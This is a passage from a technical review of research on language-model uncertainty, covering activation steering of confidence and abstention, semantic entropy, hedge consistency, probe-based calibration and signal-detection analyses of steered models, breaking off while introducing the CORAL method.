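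To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3. They built the steering vector by contrasting 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with 25 on which the preference was weaker. Gemma 3 had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The table compares the strongest steering in each direction, and its last two columns are derived from the first two.

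| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 20 | 14 |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 50 | 43 |

Steering changed how often Gemma 3 answered much more than how accurate its answers were. Reversing the vector made the model answer almost three times as many questions, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. Accuracy among the questions it answered changed by only 5.5 points.

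Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than it looks because Gemma 3 abstained when "5" was its most probable option, so shifting probability away from "5" is nearly the same as abstaining less. The vector also came from the contrast between answering and abstaining, so it necessarily included readiness to answer.

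The threshold for abstaining also followed instructions, but only loosely. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a given threshold. It abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. In their fitted model, when GPT-4o had 80% confidence in an answer, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. In all four models they tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token probability, although it was a poorer guide to correctness.

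### Does a hedge keep its meaning?

In ordinary conversation, models express doubt in words more often than in numbers. Terranova and colleagues found that readers disagree about what those words mean, but a model could still use them consistently. For example, if a model always said "perhaps" when its internal confidence was 70%, an attentive user could learn what the word meant.

Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence by the agreement among its repeated answers. For each hedge on each dataset, they averaged this confidence over the sentences that contained the hedge, and they did the same for sentences with no hedge. They then checked whether each average predicted the model's internal confidence on new questions.

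The average error was 8 to 16 points on new questions from the same dataset and 12 to 29 points on other datasets, depending on the model. A user who learned what a model's hedges meant on trivia questions could therefore misread them on mathematics. For several models, the same hedge tended to go with higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, so its meaning depended partly on how hard the questions were.

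*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using accuracy instead of internal confidence. When a model used a particular hedge, its accuracy was stable across similar questions but inconsistent across different kinds of questions.

Models also barely distinguished one hedge from another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the hedges' average internal confidence was typically only 8% to 29% of their mean. If the mean were 70%, the standard deviation would be about 6 to 20 points. For most models, the order of the hedges by internal confidence had a rank correlation of at least 0.68 between datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88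 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

Larger models used hedges more consistently across datasets but were no better at distinguishing one hedge from another. Some of this consistency may be automatic, because confusing two hedges causes little error if all of a model's hedges have nearly the same internal meaning.

### Prompting a model to hedge faithfully

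Since models rarely hedge without instructions, an obvious remedy is to ask them to. *MetaFaith* tested this on 16 models and 10 datasets. Another language model rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and the score for an answer was:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

The final score averages over levels of internal confidence, so a model cannot do well just by being sure of most of its answers. A model that always sounds certain therefore scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, roughly the score for constant certainty.

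Simple requests to express uncertainty helped a little, and including a request mattered more than its exact wording. Even with the best of five prompts for each dataset, the models' average scores were only between 0.50 and 0.62. Few-shot examples, personas and promises of reward brought modest gains at best. *MetaFaith*'s method of the same name prompts a model to reflect on its own confidence and express its doubt in the answer. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time.

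Better faithfulness did not reliably go with better calibration. For most models, *MetaFaith* found only a weak or moderate relationship between faithfulness and ECE. Two methods designed to align confidence with accuracy reduced faithfulness on the four models tested, from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Temperature scaling had mixed results.

Liu and Cohan later tried a similar reflective prompt on four models, and it made the hedges' internal meanings less distinct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of these meanings fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. A prompt can therefore bring a model's wording closer to what people expect without giving each hedge a clearer meaning.

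### What stated confidence gets right

Stated confidence does contain some information about correctness, a point Kumaran stresses. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.71, which is well above chance, and its ECE was 0.12, which is respectable for a model with no special training for the task. Users of many commercial models cannot see token probabilities, so stated confidence may be the only figure they can get from a single answer.

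Comparisons with token probabilities can also be unfair. In experiments on models without reasoning, Kumaran adjusted the token probabilities to minimise ECE on similar questions but left the stated ratings unchanged. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.09 to 0.41 on the ten-level scale, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 for the adjusted token probabilities.

On the ten-option scientific questions, Gemma 3's stated confidence was probably much better calibrated than its raw token probabilities. The model got only 29% of the questions right, and its token probabilities had to be adjusted with a temperature of 7.4 to match that accuracy. At that temperature, if the other nine options are equally likely, an adjusted probability of 30% corresponds to a raw one above 99%. The raw probabilities were therefore probably far too high, while the stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.09. However, the token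 probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.67 against 0.60).

### Steering confidence may mean steering commitment

A difference-of-means vector captures whatever differs between its two groups. In Kumaran's models without reasoning, the later decision accounted for 11% to 48% of the variation in ten-level confidence ratings after controlling for correctness, while correctness accounted for at most 5% after controlling for the decision. A vector built from high-confidence and low-confidence answers would therefore probably reflect readiness to commit much more than knowledge of which answers are right.

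Applying such a vector equally to every answer could make a model more hesitant about right and wrong answers alike. If the steering added a hedge to every answer, it would also remove the distinction between hedged and unhedged answers, which was the most consistent part of the code that Liu and Cohan studied.

The evidence for this account is still narrow. The experiments that steered abstention used only Gemma models and multiple-choice questions, and Kumaran led all three studies of confidence and commitment. The cosine similarity between the vectors for stated confidence and token probability also differed between the two Gemma models, at 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in Gemma 3, where 1 means the same direction. The Gemma 3 vectors were too similar for Kumaran to separate usefully. Steering Gemma 3's stated confidence would therefore also move the model along a direction related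 to the evidence for its answers, though uniform steering would move right and wrong answers equally.

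## What happens when a model is steered to express more uncertainty?

Researchers have steered both the wording of a model's answers and the confidence figures it states. Adding the same steering vector on every question can make a model sound much more or much less sure, but it does little to match the model's expressed uncertainty to its mistakes. Adjusting the vector's strength for each question works better. This requires a separate estimate of which questions deserve more doubt, and most of the improvement seems to come from that estimate.

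### Semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues estimated how much doubt an answer deserved with an internal uncertainty signal called semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped together answers that implied each other, so that rewordings of the same answer counted as one. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, a separate language model judges whether one answer implies another. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then:

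semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

The score for ten answers ranges from 0, when they all mean the same thing, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when no two do. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B when McDonald's sold a million burgers, its ten answers fell into groups by meaning of four, three, one, one and one, for a score of 1.42.

Semantic entropy does not detect errors that a model makes every time. Asked to divide a third by a half, the model treated "a third" as 3 and repeatedly answered 6, so the score was 0. The score can also be high when the answer is right. For a question about the winner of the 2013 Grand National, the score was 1.83 because the sampled answers named the right horse, Auroras Encore, but differed on the jockey and the finishing time.

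In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between semantic entropy and expressed uncertainty was 0.59 on trivia questions (TriviaQA), 0.38 on questions from Google searches (NQ-Open) and 0.05 on questions about people and things in Wikidata (PopQA). The PopQA correlation may be so low partly because the model consistently declined to answer 31% of those questions. When all ten responses to a question are "I don't know", expressed uncertainty is high but semantic entropy is 0.

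### Adding the same amount of doubt everywhere

Ji and colleagues first added their uncertainty vector to the middle and later layers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same strength on every question. Stronger steering made the answers sound more uncertain, and a vector built from trivia questions also worked on the other two datasets.

This sweep measured only how doubtful the answers sounded, so it shows that the vector controls wording, but not whether it added hedges to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

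In one example from Ji and colleagues, stronger steering turned a hedge into a refusal. When asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, the unsteered model correctly named the Harlem River. At steering strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, the model said it was unsure but still named the river. At 1.4, it said it could not verify the name and no longer gave the answer.

The same steering can add more doubt to some answers than to others, however. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) found 20 internal features that push the small model Qwen3-4B towards words such as "might". They strengthened these features while the model answered questions about what someone could do. As the steering got stronger, answers about improbable cases, such as chopping a carrot with a sword, became steadily more doubtful, while answers about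 probable cases became slightly less certain and then stopped changing. The model's own assessment of the question may therefore limit how much doubt steering can add, although the experiment had only 70 questions of each kind.

The same features had much less effect on numerical confidence ratings. In logic puzzles that called for uncertainty, amplifying the features made the model hedge 32 of 34 answers that it had wrongly stated as certain. In a version that allowed abstention, 30 of 82 such answers became "I don't know". But when the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, only 1 of 241 unjustified ratings of 5 changed to a lower score. Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified the features only on answers they already knew to be overconfident, so these results do not show how many justified statements of certainty the same change would weaken.

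### Adding more doubt where answers vary

Ji and colleagues then set the strength for each question from the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty:

α = (semantic entropy ÷ ln 10) − expressed uncertainty

For the McDonald's question, the first term is 1.42 ÷ 2.30 = 0.62. If expressed uncertainty were 0.20 on its scale from 0 to 1, α would be 0.42. The method sets negative values of α to zero, so it can add doubt but not remove it, and it caps the strength for each model. It steers only the answers that a classifier flags as likely errors.

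The table shows averages across the three datasets before and after steering. The last row is calculated from the others. Before steering, the models almost never hedged without refusing, so Ji and colleagues treat all the original errors as confident.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 32.4% → 22.3% | 46.9% → 29.1% | 48.1% → 34.6% | 29.7% → 23.5% |
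| All errors | 32.4% → 25.7% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 29.7% → 27.0% |
| Right answers | 48.5% → 46.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 64.1% → 62.9% |
| Refusals | 19.1% → 27.9% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 6.1% → 10.1% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 60.0% → 64.4% | 49.1% → 55.1% | 42.6% → 44.7% | 68.3% → 70.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate on the questions it answered only because it answered fewer of them. Per 1,000 questions, it refused 88 more, gave 67 fewer wrong answers and gave 21 fewer right ones. Confident errors fell by 101, because it also hedged 34 of the wrong answers it gave. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, hedged errors accounted for more than half of the fall.

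The extra refusals were well targeted. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21 right answers by refusing 88, whereas refusing 88 at random would have lost about 53. The trade is worthwhile unless the benefit of a right answer is more than about three times the harm of a wrong one. But a developer could also withhold answers with high semantic entropy without steering, and Ji and colleagues do not compare their method with that simpler rule.

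Whether a hedged error counts as an improvement depends on how readers respond to the hedge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) recommends reserving "hallucination" for confident errors, but also reporting different kinds of error separately. Otherwise, putting "I think" before a false dissertation title would improve a model's score as much as refusing to answer.

There is some evidence that steering increased expressed uncertainty mainly on incorrect responses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on incorrect responses and only from 0.17 to 0.20 on correct ones. If the incorrect responses include refusals, which is unclear from the paper, part of this rise comes from the increase in refusals. The correlation between expressed uncertainty and semantic entropy also rose, from 0.34 to 0.55, but the method is designed to close the gap between the two, so this is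 weak evidence of better calibration. Ji and colleagues do not report ECE, or an AUROC for expressed uncertainty after steering.

### Would a random vector do the same?

As a control, Ji and colleagues also steered the same flagged answers at the same strengths with random vectors. In a separate test, they kept the real vector but replaced both uncertainty measures with predictions from probes, which take less compute because they don't require repeated answers. The table shows confident errors for Llama 3.1 8B.

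| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Random vector | 20.1% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| Uncertainty vector | 19.0% | 26.2% | 21.6% |
| Uncertainty vector, with uncertainty predicted by probes | 22.3% | 28.5% | 29.7% |

On NQ-Open, random vectors reduced confident errors by 5 points and the real vector by 14, so the direction matters. On TriviaQA, however, random vectors achieved about three quarters of the real vector's reduction. One possible reason is that the classifier had already picked out likely errors, so anything that made the model change or drop those answers could remove some of them. Ji and colleagues do not report right answers or refusals for the random vectors, so we don't know how much damage these vectors did.

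The probe results suggest that choosing where to steer can matter as much as choosing the vector. On TriviaQA and PopQA, confident errors were more common after steering with the real vector guided by the probes' predictions than after steering with random vectors guided by uncertainty measured from repeated answers. A fair comparison would also need to count the right answers each method lost.

### Steering the confidence figure

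In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) steered stated confidence figures instead of wording. They used three prompts: one only to have a model solve a problem, one only to have it rate its confidence that it could solve the problem, and one to have it do both.

One probe, trained on activations from the solve-only prompt, predicted how often the model would get each question right in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5 7B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. Another probe was trained to predict stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were nearly at right angles.

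That alone is weak evidence of separation in such a large space, so Miao and Ungar also tested whether each probe depended on the other's directions. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explanatory power after they removed the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy, and the accuracy probe kept 72–96% after they removed the ten most useful for predicting confidence. The separation depends partly on the method, though. When they took differences of means on the confidence-only prompt, the cosine similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached 0.26, which is still low but far higher than chance would produce.

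To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence on each question under 11 different instructions, some urging extreme caution. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged the results over all questions. Both groups contain the same questions, so difficulty and topic should largely cancel out, leaving very little information in the vector about which questions are hard.

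Steering with this vector could move the model's confidence across much of the scale. The table shows the mean confidence on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

In these runs, the models only rated their confidence, so their ability to solve the problems did not change. The range was much narrower for Qwen2.5 7B on some other datasets, such as TruthfulQA, where its mean confidence moved from 52.6% to 64.1%. The starting points are also uncertain. Miao and Ungar give Llama's unsteered confidence on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in another, and do not explain the difference.

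Miao and Ungar say that steering lowered accuracy when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The more they changed its confidence, the more its accuracy fell, though they give no figures. They link the drop to a change in the activations. With the combined prompt, the directions for confidence and accuracy were largely opposite, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats effort as a sign of competence, which inflates its confidence on hard problems.

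That explanation is doubtful. The combined prompt asks for the confidence figure before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined one model that reasons before answering, and found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence (a rank correlation of −0.41). If effort inflated confidence, longer reasoning should go with higher confidence. The paper says the result is consistent with reasoning contamination, but also with the simpler explanation that hard questions take more words and get lower ratings. Miao and Ungar also did not steer with random vectors, so the loss of accuracy might result from any disturbance to a model while it solves a problem.

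### How good can uniform steering look?

Uniform steering can nearly eliminate ECE. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. During the rating, they subtracted a confidence vector from ten model components, always at the same strength. The answers were already fixed, so accuracy could not change. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA.

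| Strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut ECE by two thirds but made the Brier score worse. The base rate was the same, so resolution probably fell, meaning the confidence levels became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score was also 0.161 when Zhao and colleagues replaced the components' activations with fixed averages, which removes most of what they contribute about a particular answer. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would have tested directly whether the separation got worse.

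Platt scaling, a simple correction to the stated figures, did even better on ECE. It fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to examples with known outcomes. It brought ECE down to 0.008 and beat the best steering result in all four comparisons Zhao and colleagues made. They present steering as a way to understand overconfidence and do not claim that it calibrates better than existing methods.

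Their vector also seems to capture little about whether an answer is correct. They built it from the model's confident errors by comparing its activations when it rated its own wrong answer with its activations when it rated the right answer substituted in its place. In a test on Qwen2.5 3B, substituting a different but plausible wrong answer lowered the model's preference for high ratings almost as much as substituting the right one.

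However, a uniform change can improve discrimination if confidence starts near the top of the scale. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) changed confidence with prompts instead of vectors. Without special instructions, GPT-3.5 claimed 100% confidence on counting problems that it got right only half the time. When told to be very cautious and give most answers low confidence, it was right on about 90% of the answers it still rated at 100%. AUROC improved by 29% and ECE by 16%. The instruction was the same for every question, but it revealed differences that were hidden when nearly every answer got the top rating. Many small models might benefit too, since *Verbal Confidence Saturation* found that they gave the top rating about 92% of the time on average.

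### Matching the figure to a probe's prediction

No single steering strength can calibrate every question, so Miao and Ungar developed a method with two stages:

1. **Predict accuracy.** A probe reads the activations at the end of the question and predicts how often the model would get it right. Miao and Ungar correct the predictions on a separate set of questions with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls.
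2. **Steer to match.** They measure the mean confidence at strengths from −2 to 2. For each new question, they then pick the strength that should produce the predicted accuracy, and steer while the model rates its confidence.

Steering strengths of 0.5 and 0.75 gave Llama 3.1 8B mean confidence of 71.4% and 85.8% on MATH. If the probe predicts 80% accuracy on a question, the right strength is about 0.65. If it predicts 29%, the right strength is about −0.5.

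On MATH, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4–7× improvement, but the ratios calculated from their figures are 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

They used an unusual measure of calibration, comparing the model's average confidence over 50 ratings of each question with its accuracy over 50 separate attempts. If a model gets a question right half the time and states 50% confidence, its error on this measure is zero, while the ordinary Brier score would be 0.25. Their Brier scores are therefore not comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. A user would also see only one rating, which could be far from the average of all 50.

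Miao and Ungar do not report AUROC, so their results do not directly show whether discrimination improved. But their figures allow a rough estimate of how much uniform steering could have achieved. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, subtracting its average overconfidence from every rating reduces its mean squared error by ECE². For Qwen2.5 7B, that gives 0.167 − 0.36² ≈ 0.037.

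| Model | Squared error before | After subtracting the same amount from every rating (estimate) | After two-stage steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.159 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

Subtracting the same amount from the model's confidence on every question could have produced almost all of the improvement for Qwen2.5 7B and about nine tenths of it for Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model for which most of the improvement depended on changing confidence by different amounts on different questions. These are best-case estimates for subtraction, which would help less if a model was underconfident on some questions.

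### What does steering add to the probe?

In the two-stage method, the probe supplies the information about each question, and the vector only makes the model express it. The developer could simply show the user the probe's prediction. Steering might even make that prediction less accurate, because two questions with the same prediction get the same steering strength, even if the model was initially much surer about one of them. The difference that remains could help if the model's own rating contains information that the probe missed, or it could be noise. Miao and Ungar don't report the calibration of the probe's predictions alone, which would have settled this.

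In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a probe without steering the model. They trained it on activations between a model's reasoning and its answer. On trivia questions, the probe's ECE was 0.015 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On another set of factual questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.529 and 0.81 for stated confidence. Across two models and four datasets, the probe always beat stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and the Brier score.

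Showing the probe's figure has drawbacks, though. The model might write "definitely" next to a figure of 35%, and most people find a hedge easier to fit into a conversation than a percentage. Steering could make the wording match the figure. It might also affect whether the model later commits or abstains, since Kumaran found that stated confidence correlates more strongly with that decision than with correctness.

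Other methods can bring these benefits. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the hedges after the model has answered, and notes that the result can only be as good as the confidence signal it starts from. The same limit applies to steering. Xi and colleagues instead trained a model to state the probe's score, by fine-tuning it on its own responses with the confidence figures replaced by the probe's scores. On unfamiliar datasets, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Users of the trained model don't need access to its activations. Steering requires that access, and anyone who has it could also run the probe.

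A more selective intervention has improved discrimination. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve mathematics problems and then say whether it was confident in its answer. Their method rescales the outputs of attention heads rather than adding a vector, and it was applied only when a probe detected signs of a confident error after the model had answered. ECE fell from 21.9 to 11.7 points, and AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.90. The model changed "yes" to "no" on 82.2% of its confident errors and on 10.8% of its confident correct answers. For Gemma 3 4B, AUROC rose less, from 0.77 to 0.82.

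The answers had not changed, so the model's stated confidence had become a better guide to which of them were right. But the information about which answers were right again came from a probe that the researchers had trained on right and wrong answers. The experiment shows that an intervention can use such information while preserving most of the model's justified confidence.

### Does the model already know when it is wrong?

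Miao and Ungar argue that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", meaning that the model has the information it needs but does not use it when stating its confidence. If so, steering adds no outside information, because the probe's prediction comes from the model's own activations.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) supports this view. It found that when models received corrupted inputs partway through a computation, their activations clearly reflected the corruption, but their stated confidence acted as a yes-or-no check on whether the answer looked plausible.

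However, a probe may extract information that the model itself does not use. Miao and Ungar trained their probe on thousands of outcomes showing which questions the model got right. The probe could learn from these that certain kinds of problem are hard, even if the model does not use the corresponding activations as a sign of likely failure. The information is also incomplete, since the accuracy probe explained at most 55% of the variation in Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on new questions.

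Other probes have predicted correctness less well. In their study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues found that activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 they got from token probabilities. Xi and colleagues found that their probe mostly identified which questions a model could answer. When the probe had to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for the other model.

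A probe of this kind might detect that a model rarely knows the titles of computer science dissertations, and steering could then make the model hedge. The probe would be much less useful for telling the right title from a wrong one. Miao and Ungar's method cannot tell them apart at all, because the model rates its confidence without seeing an answer, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same rating.

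### Larger models and longer answers

There is little evidence from larger models. When Ji and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, confident errors fell by 21%, compared with 31% for the 8B model. The larger model may have had less room to improve, since its expressed uncertainty already had a correlation of 0.60 with semantic entropy before steering, while the 8B model's had a correlation of 0.34. Zhao and colleagues extended their uniform method from models with 3 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, and reduced the larger model's ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. Miao and Ungar tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they say it remains open whether accuracy and confidence have separate directions in larger ones.

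All these experiments used questions with short or checkable answers. A longer answer can mix reliable claims with doubtful ones, so steering the whole answer at one strength would hedge both. To hedge only the doubtful claims, a method would need to estimate the uncertainty of each claim separately.

Semantic entropy can provide such estimates, but it takes a lot of computation. *SeSE* (2025) describes splitting the text into individual claims, writing several questions that each claim would answer, having the model answer them afresh, and averaging the entropy for each claim. With ten claims, three questions per claim and ten answers per question, one passage would require 300 extra answers. The model would also have to write the passage twice, first without steering and then with it, because the claims must exist before their uncertainty can be measured.

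## Does steering change what a model can tell apart, or only how readily it commits?

Two recent experiments on steered models measured sensitivity and criterion separately. In one, the model judged whether to call a tool, and in the other, whether a building was safe after an earthquake. Both tasks resemble answering a factual question in that the model weighs evidence and then commits or holds back. But the model doesn't have to recall a fact or choose how to word its doubt, so the results may not carry over to hedging.

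### Calling a tool more readily

Dong and colleagues steered models on 600 requests, half of which needed a tool. They derived the steering direction from a different set of questions, which asked whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as whether a humidifier would help in a very dry room. They trained a linear probe to predict the model's own yes-or-no answers from its activations, without using the correct answers, and took the probe's weights as the direction. The table shows the results for five models.

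| Model | Requests on which it called the tool | Criterion (c) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 50% | 0.10 → 0.01 | +0.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% → 29% | 0.78 → 0.59 | +0.2 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 37% → 55% | 0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 points |
| Phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 points |

All five models became readier to act without becoming much more accurate. But Dong and colleagues chose the steering strength in a way that partly guaranteed that sensitivity (d′) would look stable. They tried many strengths, discarded any that changed d′ by more than 25%, and kept the one with the lowest criterion of the rest. One of the eleven further models they tested had no strength that kept d′ within that limit.

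A 25% allowance is generous, as Mistral's results show. Mistral's criterion moved from reluctant to nearly neutral. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of request, that should have raised accuracy by about a point if d′ had stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Under the usual assumption of normal curves with equal spread, these figures imply that d′ fell from about 1.15 to 0.9. Steering therefore seems to have reduced Mistral's sensitivity by more than a fifth, which is just within the limit.

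### Training a model to copy its steered self

A second experiment gives better evidence that sensitivity can stay the same. Dong and colleagues used distillation to build the effect of steering into the weights of four models. They trained each unsteered model to match the next-token probabilities of its steered copy.

The steering strength was chosen using only the physical questions, and the trained models were then tested on six unrelated benchmarks. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that could be scored. AUROC changed by less than 0.02 on the five benchmarks where it could be calculated from the answer probabilities. The strength had not been chosen to keep AUROC stable on those benchmarks, so its stability was a real finding.

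Dong and colleagues tested a much simpler change than steering on benchmarks with a fixed answer token. They added a constant to that token's score, using fifty labelled examples to choose its size. This matched steering, tuned in the same way, in 19 of 20 comparisons.

Training on the right answers raised sensitivity, and accuracy on new physical questions rose by 17 to 24 points. The improvement did not carry over to the other benchmarks, where training on shuffled labels changed the results about as much. Letting models reason before answering significantly raised sensitivity only in those with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Several larger models mainly became readier to act.

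### A fear vector and 65 buildings

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, steered a model that rates buildings from photographs taken after earthquakes. Without steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings in the test set and none of the 28 other buildings. Zhou removed pictures that showed structural damage from a set of frightening photographs, then made a steering vector by contrasting the rest with neutral ones. With this vector added, the model flagged 28 of the unsafe buildings and 10 of the others.

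The criterion fell from 1.35 to −0.16, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect, and the model flagged no buildings. A happiness vector at the same strength barely changed how many unsafe buildings the model caught.

Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.52 to 1.03, but this drop is much less certain than the shift in criterion. The unsteered model raised no false alarms, which would make its d′ infinite under the ordinary formula, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. If the unsteered model had wrongly flagged just one building, its corrected d′ would have been 1.03 and the drop would have disappeared, though the criterion would still have moved by about 1.3. A random vector of the same size cut d′ by 0.60, apparently more than the fear vector did, but this change came from only two extra correct flags and two false alarms.

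Zhou also lowered the unsteered model's probability threshold until it flagged 38 buildings, as many as the steered model. Its d′ was then 0.53, about half the steered model's. This gap would be surprising if steering only moved a threshold. But the steered model made only three more correct flags (28 compared with 25) and three fewer false alarms (10 compared with 13).

The model first described the photographs and then chose a rating. Steering only the descriptions produced 94% of the increase in unsafe buildings caught, while steering only the rating produced 6%. The lower criterion therefore came mostly from changes in how the model described the buildings. Signal detection measures show how a model's decisions changed, but not which step changed them.

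### Would another vector have done the same?

Dong and colleagues found that 11 of 16 models called a tool significantly more readily when steered. But only four of those 11 passed all of the study's checks, one of which required the effect to be at least three times as large as that of any control direction.

In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) tested steering on 624 chest X-rays. They asked three models whether each patient had pneumonia and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia cases a model catches with the share of its positive answers that are right.

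For one model, MedGemma, a vector made from statements about pneumonia raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.87, but so did a vector made from generic yes-style and no-style prompts. Farina and colleagues then used separate X-rays to choose a good threshold for each version of the model. With these thresholds, the unsteered model scored 0.89 and the steered versions 0.89 to 0.90, so changing the threshold achieved as much as steering.

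For a second model, CheXOne, the results from all three vectors fell within or near the range from 20 random vectors. For the third model, NV-Reason, F1 still rose after threshold adjustment, from 0.77 to 0.86 with the pneumonia statements and to 0.87 with a vector made from X-rays. Before steering, NV-Reason had given very little probability to either "Yes" or "No", so part of the gain may have come from making it answer in the expected format.

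### Steering towards an idea or towards the letter C

Answer labels can also make results misleading. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested this with questions about whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected. The steering vectors came from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The researchers then changed what the letters meant and applied the same vectors.

With the original lettering, steering increased the model's preference for the target answer by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. In one version where every letter had a new meaning, steering still increased the preference for the old target letter by 3.07, while the preference for the intended meaning fell by 0.97. A vector meant to favour "expected" could therefore push the model towards "C" even when C meant something else.

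On a dataset of moral judgements about actions, however, the effect of steering depended more on the meaning of the answers than on their letters.

The same problem could affect experiments on confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 to abstain more or less often, option 5 always meant abstaining. Their vector may have changed the model's preference for the token "5" as well as its confidence. Moving the abstention option to a different number would help separate the two effects.

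Dong and colleagues found a similar bias towards particular words. Four of their models seemed reluctant to use tools, but still usually answered "No" when asked whether using the tool would be a mistake. Reversing the wording of the physical questions also reversed most of the shift from distillation, so the models had largely learned to prefer "Yes". But this preference did not explain the whole effect, because on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, models trained on a steered copy moved further than models trained on a copy that simply favoured "Yes".

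### CORAL corrects the output

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report larger improvements. Their method is for multiple-choice questions and targets correctness directly:

1. **Record the activations.** The model processes the question with each option in turn.
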